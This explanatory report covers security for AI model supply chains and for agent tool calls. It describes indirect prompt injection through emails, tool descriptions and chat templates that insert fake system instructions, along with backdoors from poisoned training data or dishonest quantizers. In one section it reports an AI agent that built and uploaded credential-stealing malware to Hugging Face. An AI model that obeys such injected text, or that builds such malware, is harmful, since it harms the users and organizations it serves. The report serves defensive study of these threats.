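# Supply chain security for AI models and runtime controls on agent tool use

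## How models reach users, how agents act, and where an attacker can enter

An organization that uses AI seldom builds the whole system itself. It downloads a model someone else trained, runs it on software others wrote, and connects it to tools that third parties may operate. These parts, and the people and sites that supply them, form the AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) divides it into six kinds of component: training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An attacker who corrupts any of them can reach the organizations that later use it.

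Supply chain security covers the checks that an organization makes on such parts before loading them. Runtime controls apply while the system is running and determine whether a given action may go ahead. They matter most for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools.

A hypothetical company wants an AI assistant to help with its supplier invoices. It picks an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets the public download the model itself, from a model hub (a site, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download published models). The original is too big for the company's server, so the company takes a compressed copy made by another user of the hub. It also gets an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, from outside the company and uses it to connect the model to its mailbox, invoice records and payment system. The assistant can now read a supplier's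 email, look up the invoice and pay it.

### From training data to a running model

A stored language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the model over a mass of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) compares this with making ordinary software. Training data are roughly equivalent to dependencies (the outside code a program relies on), the training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the trained model to the finished program. The comparison breaks down in a way that matters for security, because an engineer can read source code to see what it does but has no comparable way to read the weights.

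The developer saves the weights to files and uploads them to a hub, along with the other files a user needs, such as a configuration and a template that formats a conversation as a single text. A model card describes the model's intended use, test results and risks. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that readers have to trust the card, because nothing prevents a publisher from lying in it. Cards also tend to be vague about the training data.

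Other people then change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. This costs far less than training from scratch. Fine-tuning produces new weights, so any assurance the developer gave about the old weights does not cover them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore treats fresh measurement and signing as a requirement after each such update.

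The compression step in the company's case is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains how this works in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own hardware. The quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a short code, often of 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. The software that runs the model multiplies the code by the scale to recover an approximate weight (some variants also store an offset). The quantizing program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and it may weight that search by statistics from running the model over sample text. The finished file therefore depends on the original weights, the recipe and the sample statistics. It can even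 depend on how the quantizing program was compiled, since small differences in arithmetic can change which scale the program chooses.

The last step is loading, when software on the company's server reads the file into memory and starts the model. Some file formats can carry code that runs during this step.

Models flagged as unsafe can spread into other code, models and applications. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public GitHub code, across more than 5,000 repositories. They also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives and over 1,200 deployed applications. One flagged text classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads, had 24 models fine-tuned from it. Nguyen and colleagues also extracted recurring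 code patterns from a narrower set of 1,156 Python files and found no step in those patterns that verified where a model came from.

These figures measure exposure, not harm. Code that names a model may never load it, and a firm's application code would not show that the firm vets models at a central download server. Still, the figures suggest that many developers load whatever the hub delivers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives two questions such a developer should be able to answer: "What model is this?" and "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?"

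### Unaltered, authentic, safe

A statement that a model file has been checked could mean that the bytes are unaltered, that the maker is who it claims to be, or that the model behaves safely. People often treat these as the same claim, but each needs its own evidence.

Integrity is the claim that the bytes have not changed since some earlier point. The usual test is a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. The company computes the digest of its download and compares it with the published one. For a model made of many files, a manifest lists every file with its digest. The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published digest, since an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the digest. It also covers only the listed files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes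 an attacker who pairs the original weights, whose digest still matches, with a modified wrapper and metadata, then uploads the bundle as if it were the official release.

Authenticity concerns who made a file. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for the file's exact bytes. Only the holder of the secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Because the signature covers the file's digest, it also shows that nobody has altered the file since the signing. It does not show that the signer deserves trust, since an account whose name resembles a famous developer's can also issue a valid signature.

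The company's file is also harder to verify because two parties made it. If the developer signed the original weights, that signature does not match the quantized copy, whose bytes are different. The person who made the copy could sign it to show who made it, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantizer can just as validly sign a file containing a backdoor, which is planted behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To check that the copy was faithfully made from the original, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare the results.

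Neither a digest nor a signature shows whether a model behaves safely when it runs. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who propose a signing system for models, concede that signing alone gives users no information about what a model does or how its maker produced it. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, a company can receive the developer's exact files with a backdoor inside. An unsigned model from an anonymous uploader may still behave well. Evidence of safe behavior has to come from tests, which are less conclusive than checking whether two digests match. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained-in guarantee as conditional and statistical. It holds with some probability, which depends on the surrounding context and on the inputs, some of which an attacker can choose.

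### How an agent acts

Christodorescu and colleagues describe agentic computing as AI models interacting with computer systems on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The text it receives at a given step is its context. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, divides the model's output into ordinary replies and structured tool calls, which are requests for software to perform a named action with given arguments.

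The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how such requests travel. The application that runs the agent is the host. Inside it, a client exchanges messages with an MCP server, and the server offers the tools. With the message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), paying one invoice could go like this:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of permitted arguments for each one. Here the tools are `read_email`, `find_invoice` and `make_payment`.
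2. An employee types a request to pay the invoice that a paper supplier sent this morning. The host puts together the context from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the employee's request.
3. The model outputs a call to `read_email`. The client passes it to the server, and the host adds the text of the email to the context.
4. With the email now in its context, the model outputs a call to `find_invoice` for number 4471. The server returns the amount due, 8,200 euros, and the supplier's bank account on file.
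5. The model outputs a call to `make_payment` with that amount and that account. The server sends the order to the bank.
6. The confirmation enters the context, and the model writes a short reply to the employee.

The model only produces a request, and ordinary software carries it out, so the model never interacts with the bank directly. An enforcement point, which is software outside the model, can sit between the two and stop a call before it takes effect. The Model Context Protocol's architecture description makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but the wording is "should" rather than "must", so the company could follow the protocol and still let payments go out unattended.

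Since the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, each request is sent without a session and names the tool in its headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes a single call easy to inspect. But whether a payment makes sense often depends on earlier emails and records, which the enforcement point must get some other way.

One could instead train the model to refuse bad payments. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that security engineers hesitate to rely on this alone because even if a gatekeeper denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets through.

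### Four ways into the invoice assistant

An attacker can first enter through the training data. Someone who can place text where the developer will collect it may be able to plant a backdoor that makes the finished model, for example, pay a different account whenever an email contains a particular odd phrase. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that demonstrates this kind of poisoning. Insiders are also a danger at this stage. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

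An attacker can also replace or alter the model file after training, for example by using a stolen account. Research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, where some maintainers can change hundreds of models. Attackers can instead impersonate a publisher by using a convincing name, without stealing an account. Whoever quantizes a model can also alter its weights while compressing them. The 198 popular GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from 61 publishers, about three each, so an attacker who controlled one publisher's account could tamper with several widely used files.

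The software around the model gives attackers a third way in. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* cites the case of PyTorch, a framework for training and running models, where a compromised dependency let attackers steal SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. A malicious MCP server can misuse the calls it receives, and it can also influence the model through its tool descriptions, which go straight into the context. Christodorescu and colleagues class MCP descriptions as instructions from outside. The protocol also lets a server's list of tools change over time, so a server that looked harmless when the company installed it may offer different tools a month later.

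Finally, anyone who can send the company an email can put text in front of the model. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker redirects an agent by planting text in content the agent reads. This works because the email enters the same context as everything else. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) shows the injected instruction alongside the system prompt and the user's task, where the model may carry it out instead of the user's request. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public attack competition, describes a fake marketing email with instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack succeeded, the summary looked ordinary to the user.

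Hostile text does not have to contain an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. In one of the paper's cases, a buyer's evidence in a dispute claims a refund of $1,074.99, but the order record, which the user has named as the basis for the amount, authorizes $899.99. The paper supplier could do much the same by writing that invoice 4471 comes to 9,800 euros. The supplier may state the amount it is requesting, but the company's records determine the amount owed.

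This definition seems more useful than a ban on outside instructions, since agents often need those. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent summarizing a software issue learns from the page that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarizes both. But somebody has to specify who decides what. Zhang and colleagues include that information in the user's request in every test case, while an employee typing one line about an invoice probably won't include it.

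The table sets the four openings against the two moments at which the company can intervene.

| Entry point | Could a check before loading stop it? | Could a check before a tool call stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Perhaps, if tests of the weights reveal the backdoor; digests and signatures will not | It could block a forbidden payment, but the backdoor remains |
| Replaced or altered model file | Yes, if the change came after a trusted party signed the file; not if the quantizer made the change and then signed | It could block a forbidden payment, but not code that runs during loading |
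| Malicious package or tool server | Yes, if the company recognizes the bad version; not if the server changes later | Only for harm that passes through a call the company inspects |
| Hostile text in an email | No, the email arrives after loading | Yes, if the payment breaks a rule; less surely if the email only changes the amount of a payment that is due |

The right-hand column applies only if harmful actions pass through the enforcement point, and some never do. A malicious package on the company's server can open a network connection without a tool call. A malicious payment server can accept a correct call for 8,200 euros to the right account, send the money somewhere else and return a confirmation that looks normal.

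## How loading a model can run an attacker's code, and how files are scanned

Loading a model can run an attacker's code before the model produces any output, so checks on tool calls don't prevent it. A model's weights are numbers, and the software needs to know how to arrange them into a working model. Some file formats supply that information as instructions that the computer runs. If the invoice company loads such a file from a stranger, the stranger's instructions run with all the access the loading program has, which may include stored passwords and the internal network.

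### Why reading a pickle file can execute code

Pickle is the built-in way for programs in Python, the main language of machine learning, to save an object to disk. It can store almost anything a Python program holds in memory, and popular libraries such as PyTorch adopted it for saving models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to the way Python reads the file back. A pickle file is a short program that Python runs one instruction at a time, and the object left at the end is the loaded model. Most instructions only create data such as numbers and lists, but some import a function from any Python library on the machine, and others call that function with arguments the file supplies.

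When pickle saves a model, it can record the name and arguments of a function for Python to call on loading. A library that keeps its weights in a separate file, for example, can legitimately use this to read the weights back in and put them in place. But pickle doesn't limit which function a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs an operating system command. The command runs while Python is still reading the file, whether or not the file contains a model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository with no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. The repository had 108 downloads in three days.

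Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, and Python's own documentation tells users not to load pickle files they do not trust, but the format is still common. Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and those with only pickle models accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. Together, the studies suggest that new models use pickle much less, while people still download the old pickle models. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies covered different sets of repositories and identified pickle files differently.

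### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative to pickle, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds weight values and has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so reading one takes only a few simple operations and can't run an attacker's code the way loading a pickle file can. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format and that people generally regard it as secure.

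A repository that offers a model in safetensors may still contain pickle files. Publishers who convert a model often leave the pickle copy in place for older software, and people who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings. Kellas and colleagues found such files even beside fine-tuned copies of recent language models that the original developers had released as safetensors.

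Weights cannot run without an architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) points out that sharing only weights shifts the question of trust to the components that supply the architecture. Often the architecture comes from a library the user already has. Otherwise, the publisher can put Python code in the repository, and an entry in the model's configuration file, `config.json`, can direct the loading library to that code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs the code if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. This setting lets the publisher run any code, whatever the format of the weights.

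A configuration file can be dangerous even without accompanying code if the library that loads it has a flaw. Keras, another machine learning framework, has its own supposedly safe format and a "safe mode" for loading. Digregorio and colleagues describe a vulnerability disclosed in early 2025 that let a file in that format run an attacker's code even with safe mode on. They collected seven such publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Keras and one in PyTorch. A format's safety therefore depends partly on keeping the software that reads it up to date.

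The remaining route, which matters most for the invoice company, is the chat template that formats each conversation for the model. The template is a small program written in a templating language called Jinja. The company's quantized copy is in the GGUF format, which stores the template inside the model file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* explains that GGUF is appealing because one file contains everything the user needs to run the model. This also means that whoever made the quantized copy chose the template.

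A hostile template may be able to run code on the server if the software processes templates without a sandbox (a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine). Even inside a sandbox, it can add sentences to every prompt. This requires no software flaw, because templates normally add text to prompts. The effect resembles the indirect prompt injection in a supplier's email, except that the attacker's text appears in every conversation and can occupy the place of the system prompt.

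In November 2026 one attacker tried several of these methods at once. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the investigation by JFrog, a software security company. On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published a model described as a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template contained a separate attempt to escape its sandbox. The code collected passwords and keys from the machine that loaded the model and posted them to a repository the attacker controlled. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the files. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the code published the agent's API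 key and database password.

Current default settings stop part of this attack. PyTorch 2.6 and later refuse the pickle files, and Transformers processes the template in a sandbox, though some other servers don't use one. Neither default protects a user who has set `trust_remote_code=True`. Five hours later the same account published another malicious model, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

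The same weaknesses exist in software that loads datasets. In July 2026, attackers entered Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. They used a template injection in a dataset's configuration and a dataset loader that ran remote code.

An attacker can also simply persuade people to run a malicious program. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. Its `loader.py` script fetched and ran password-stealing software on Windows. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though the download count does not measure how many people ran the script. The safetensors format would not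 have protected those who did.

### Blocking known-bad functions, or allowing only necessary ones

Most tools that inspect model files concentrate on pickle. A scanner examines the file before anyone loads it and reports what looks dangerous. ModelScan, for example, has a list of functions that attackers are known to use and raises an alert when a file refers to one. A restricted loader works during loading and refuses any function that isn't on its list of permitted ones.

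PyTorch has a restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, which is on by default from version 2.6. Its allowlist is fixed and suits models made with PyTorch's own components. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that the loader would have refused at least one model in 15.4% of them. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, switched the protection off in their loading function because their models would not load with it, so flair's users lose the protection, probably without knowing it.

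PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, tries to avoid this by writing a separate list for each library. It works as follows:

1. The user specifies the library and the class of model to expect, for example a text tagger from flair.
2. PickleBall reads the library's source code and lists every type of object that such a model can contain, then every type those objects can contain, until it finds nothing new.
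3. From this it produces two lists, one of the things a file may import and a shorter one of the functions it may call.
4. During loading, PickleBall refuses any call outside the second list. If the file imports something outside the first list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object that raises an error only if something later uses it.

The dummy object is there because harmless files often contain leftovers, such as training records, that aren't needed to run the model. Writing the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the median increase in loading time was under 2%. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them.

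Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and three other tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two. PickleBall stopped all 84 but refused 51 of the harmless models (20.2%). PyTorch's loader also stopped all 84 but refused 95 harmless models (37.7%). ModelScan raised false alarms on 6.3% of the harmless models and missed 10.7% of the malicious ones. ModelTracer, which runs a file and looks for a short list of suspicious actions, raised no false alarms but missed 47.6% of the malicious models.

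The refusals were very uneven. PyTorch's loader accepted every harmless model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. Of PickleBall's 51 refusals, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Its 20.2% refusal rate therefore reflects the number of YOLO models in the test more than what a given company would experience. A company that uses a single library can test in an afternoon whether its models load.

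PickleBall's perfect catch rate comes from 84 files that each used at least one function it doesn't permit. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might build something harmful from permitted functions alone, though they knew of no such attack.

### Judging how a file uses a function

Scanners that rely on lists of function names can misjudge files, because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches a named part of an object, appears in ordinary YOLO models and can also appear in attacks. DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, instead examines what the file does with each function. It starts the machine learning library's normal loading process but takes over when the library reaches the pickle instructions. It works through them without carrying out the sensitive ones and records what each would have done. It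 then discards routine steps and uses a language model to judge whether the remaining behavior fits the rebuilding of a model. In one malicious file, discarding routine steps reduced the record from 258 steps to two, which showed the file passing a string of code to a function that executes it.

The test set had 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO caught all 92 and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones, averaged over three runs. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, also caught every malicious file it managed to scan, but it raised false alarms on 28.7% of the harmless ones. DITTO took about four seconds per file and the older scanners about a fifth of a second, a difference that hardly matters for a company loading one model.

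The comparison somewhat favors DITTO because Qin and colleagues took only about a third of the files from PickleBall's test set. The rest came from their own study of where existing scanners fall short, and included 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had wrongly labeled unsafe. The result also depends on which language model DITTO uses to classify the files. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, it missed none of the 92 malicious files. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it caught them all and flagged no harmless files. Anyone who switches to a cheaper model should therefore test the scanner again. Qin and colleagues ran only a preliminary test against an attacker who knows that a language model will read the record.

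### Watching a model while it loads

Digregorio and colleagues' tool, RE-MOAT, does not depend on pickle. Loading a model requires only a small, predictable set of requests to the operating system, such as reading the model file and reserving memory. There is no good reason for a model on the local disk to contact a remote server. RE-MOAT actually loads the file, records every request to the operating system and reports any that is not on a list of expected actions. The researchers drew up the lists by watching about 1,600 models load and run, and checked each entry by hand. The lists have between 4 and 21 entries for each combination of framework and phase of use.

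They then ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. It flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. This is good evidence of a low false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when malicious files are this rare. The test doesn't show what share of malicious files RE-MOAT catches, because nobody established how many were among the 77,951 it did not flag. The researchers excluded another 10,815 files that needed additional software to load.

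Digregorio and colleagues measured RE-MOAT's catch rate on a slightly trimmed version of PickleBall's test set, and the result depends on which files count as malicious. Under the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files, or 26.2%. Digregorio and colleagues argue that these 21 are harmless, because 18 only use a code-running function to print a message or do something similar, and most of the others fail or never run their code. With those files relabeled as harmless, RE-MOAT made no errors. The 24 files that DITTO missed with GPT-4.1-nano were also demonstrations of an attack pattern.

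Both labelings are defensible. Someone counting real attacks would want to leave the demonstrations out. A company deciding whether to load a file would probably want to know that it runs code no model needs, even if that code currently only prints a greeting, so the 26.2% figure is more useful for that decision.

| Tool | How it decides | Test set (malicious / harmless) | Malicious files caught | Harmless files blocked or flagged |
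|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Known-bad functions | Kellas and colleagues, 84 / 252 | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file, looks for known-bad actions | Same | 52.4% | 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | One fixed list of permitted functions | Same | 100% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | A list of permitted functions for each library | Same | 100% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | Known-bad functions | Qin and colleagues, 92 / 959 | 91.6% | 4.9% |
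| PickleScan | Known-bad and known-good functions | Same | 100% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | A short list of permitted functions | Same | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | How the file uses each function | Same | 100% | 0.7% |
| RE-MOAT, original labels | Runs the file, allows only expected actions | Digregorio and colleagues, 80 / 254 | 73.8% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT, revised labels | Same | Digregorio and colleagues, 59 / 275 | 100% | 0% |

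The rates on Qin and colleagues' set cover only the files that each tool scanned successfully. ModelScan scanned 79.3% of the files and gave no verdict on the rest. Settings also affect the rates. Fickling flagged 99.5% of harmless files in Qin and colleagues' test, where it ran with its default list, but 37.8% when Digregorio and colleagues ran it on PickleBall's files under the original labels.

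The tools also protect users differently when they work correctly. A restricted loader stops the attack, while a scanner gives a warning that somebody has to act on. RE-MOAT as built only logs activity, so a malicious action may already have happened by the time it is reported. It should therefore run on an isolated machine, away from the invoice records. Digregorio and colleagues also do not claim that it would work against an attacker who tries to avoid being observed.

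### Warnings on the hub, and what developers do with them

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and displays the results. Qin and colleagues looked up 8,859 pickle files with available results from popular recent repositories. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as deserving caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers inspected the 21 files marked unsafe by hand and found nothing malicious. Developers who see cautions on about a third of pickle files, and learn that the "unsafe" labels are often wrong too, will presumably start ignoring both.

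Scanners can also miss malicious models. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a fake model that was found when every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Even a correct warning does not necessarily stop a download. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository with malicious pickle files that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but anyone could still download.

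Nguyen and colleagues traced flagged models and found 22.1% of them in public GitHub code. A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Hugging Face made the most referenced model on the list for testing software. The one with the most fine-tuned descendants is YOLO11, which Qin and colleagues use as an example of a harmless model that three scanners wrongly flag. The 22.1% is therefore best read as a measure of how often developers use models despite a public warning, and some of those developers were right to ignore it.

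How developers load the models is more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues found no provenance checks in the recurring code patterns. They also found 533 places that loaded a model flagged for containing code that runs on loading, in a way that could trigger that code. In 272 of them, the developer had used a loading function with no safeguard, and in the other 261, the developer had left out or disabled an available safeguard. Separately, 48 places set `trust_remote_code=True`. The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger because it includes code that never mentions PyTorch's weights-only setting, which recent versions of PyTorch turn on by default. This supports making safe behavior the default, since it protects developers who never considered the risk.

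### Five malicious GGUF repositories

On 26 November 2026, two days after JFrog's discovery, the security research site malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, with a combined 2,428 downloads by the following day. No default setting in PyTorch would have protected users from these repositories.

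One account had uploaded two models with a Windows program hidden in the file after the weights. The program could steal passwords and give the attacker remote control. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with templates that made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted the command into a terminal, it would extract and start the hidden program. The other account's three models targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it.

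Loading the model did not run any code in either case. The attacks needed a person willing to paste a command or an agent permitted to run one. The invoice assistant has no tool for running commands, so these templates would have failed against it. But an inserted instruction to pay a different account would need only the tools it already has.

A download count cannot support the figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of malspark's post. Anyone who downloaded one of the first account's models before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that triggers it. Some downloaders may never have run the model, and others would have ignored a strange command at the top of an answer. ThreatRoundup gives no count of infected machines. The count of five, however, is a minimum, because the scan could find only what it was designed to look for, and a backdoor in the weights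 would not show up in a template.

According to malspark, all five repositories were still online on 27 November, and neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners had raised an alert on them. The templates changed four days after the account created its repositories, so a clean scan covers only the version that was scanned. The company can protect itself by keeping to one version and, as ThreatRoundup recommends, giving its software a reviewed template instead of the one inside the file. A person can review a template because, unlike the weights, it is short, readable text.

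## Signing a model and checking the signature before use

A scan of a model file helps only if the company later loads the same file. Signing lets the company confirm this, and also confirm who published the file, as long as it knows whose signature to expect. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a signature as a way to attach someone's name to a claim about a model. The guide distinguishes integrity claims, which give the model's digest; provenance claims, which give the process and inputs that produced the model; and property claims, which cover anything else the signer wants to assert, such as a test score.

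CoSAI advises users to decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature, and only then rely on the claim. The signature proves who made the claim but not that it is true. This hardly matters for an integrity claim, because users can compute the digest themselves. But if a signer invents a test score, the signature only shows users whom to stop trusting. The signing tool that CoSAI recommends handled integrity claims when the guide came out, and its developers planned to add signed provenance later.

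### From file digests to a signed manifest

That tool uses a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any model format and keeps the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Signing and checking work like this:

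1. The publisher's signing program computes a digest for each file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into units the model can process).
2. The program lists the files and their digests in a manifest. The manifest has a fixed layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. The program signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file on the list.
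4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the program also records the signature in a public transparency log.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, computes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If any digest differs, the check fails.

If each file has its own signature, someone could combine new weights with an old configuration, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over the list of file digests prevents this. CoSAI points out that keeping a separate digest for each file lets a computer calculate several at once. It also lets a user who downloads only the safetensors version of a model check those files without fetching the pickle ones.

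Files unlisted in the manifest need attention too, since an attacker might leave the signed files alone and add a malicious pickle file beside them. CoSAI suggests hubs could reject models containing unlisted files. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to make sure, before verifying their local copy, that nobody has added, removed or changed a file.

### Why the user has to name the signer

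Publishers have traditionally signed with a secret key that they keep for years, and anyone who steals the key can sign as the publisher until somebody notices. Sigstore avoids this by tying each signature to a login, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The publisher, or the automated job that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider, which issues a token stating who logged in. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links a public key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then stores the signature and the certificate in its transparency log. The log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

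According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the user's program checks that the signature matches the public key in the certificate, that Sigstore issued the certificate, and that the log contains the record. A stranger's signature can pass all three checks, because anyone with an account at a supported identity provider can get a certificate. The user must therefore also include in the verification command the identity they expect and the provider that should have confirmed it. For IBM's Granite models, the expected identity is granite.preview@ibm.com.

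The user has to get that address from somewhere reliable. As with a published digest, an attacker who controls the model's page on the hub could replace the address along with the files, so IBM's own website is a better source. Small publishers are harder to verify. The person who quantized the company's model may be known only by a username, in which case a signature can show at most that the same person signed the previous version.

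Sigstore presents the log as protection against a rogue insider who releases a model in the employer's name. The log makes the insider's signature public, but somebody at the employer has to watch for unexpected entries. The log also doesn't record where a user got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that an artifact uploaded to two sites has the same signature on both. This is convenient for a company that keeps its own mirror of approved models, but it also allows a look-alike page to offer a genuine, correctly signed model alongside malicious installation instructions.

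### Which attacks the invoice company would catch

Suppose the person who quantized the company's model signs it through Sigstore, and the company has a reliable record of that person's identity. If an attacker breaks into the hub and swaps the file, the check fails because the new file's digest doesn't match the manifest. The attacker could write and sign a new manifest, but the certificate would name someone other than the signer the company specified, so the check would still fail. If the company accepted any valid signature, the swapped file would pass with the new manifest.

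If an author signs a malicious model, it still passes the signature check because the digests match and the certificate is in the right person's name. Liu and Tsai warned of this problem with dishonest quantizers.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes a signature check for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of machines. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage could bring back an earlier release, perhaps one with a known flaw, or substitute a different model by the same publisher. Either would pass a check of the signer alone, because both have genuine signatures. The proposed policy therefore also specifies the model's name and, where possible, its version. Preventing rollback completely is still an open question in the proposal.

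The company can also record the digest of the exact copy it reviewed and refuse anything else, which Kliukovkin calls digest pinning. For a model with many files, the company records a digest of the whole manifest. Pinning would have helped with the GGUF repositories that malspark found in November 2026, where the attacker uploaded clean chat templates and replaced them days later. The account owner could have signed both versions, but only the first would have matched a digest recorded during the review.

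| What the attacker does | Check for the expected signer | Check against the reviewed copy's digest |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the file on the hub | Fails | Fails |
| Swaps the file and signs it under another name | Fails, but passes if the company accepts any signer | Fails |
| Swaps the file and deletes the signature | Fails only if a missing signature blocks loading | Fails |
| Brings back an older signed version | Passes unless the policy names the version | Fails |
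| Signs a malicious update with the publisher's stolen login | Passes | Fails |
| Publishes a malicious model under its own name | Passes | Passes if the company's review missed the problem |

The pinned digest in the right-hand column looks better in every row, but it doesn't show whether the reviewed copy was genuine, and it blocks every update until someone reviews the new version. The two checks work well together because the company can use the signature to decide whether to review a new version, then pin the digest of the version it approves.

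### Checking while the file downloads

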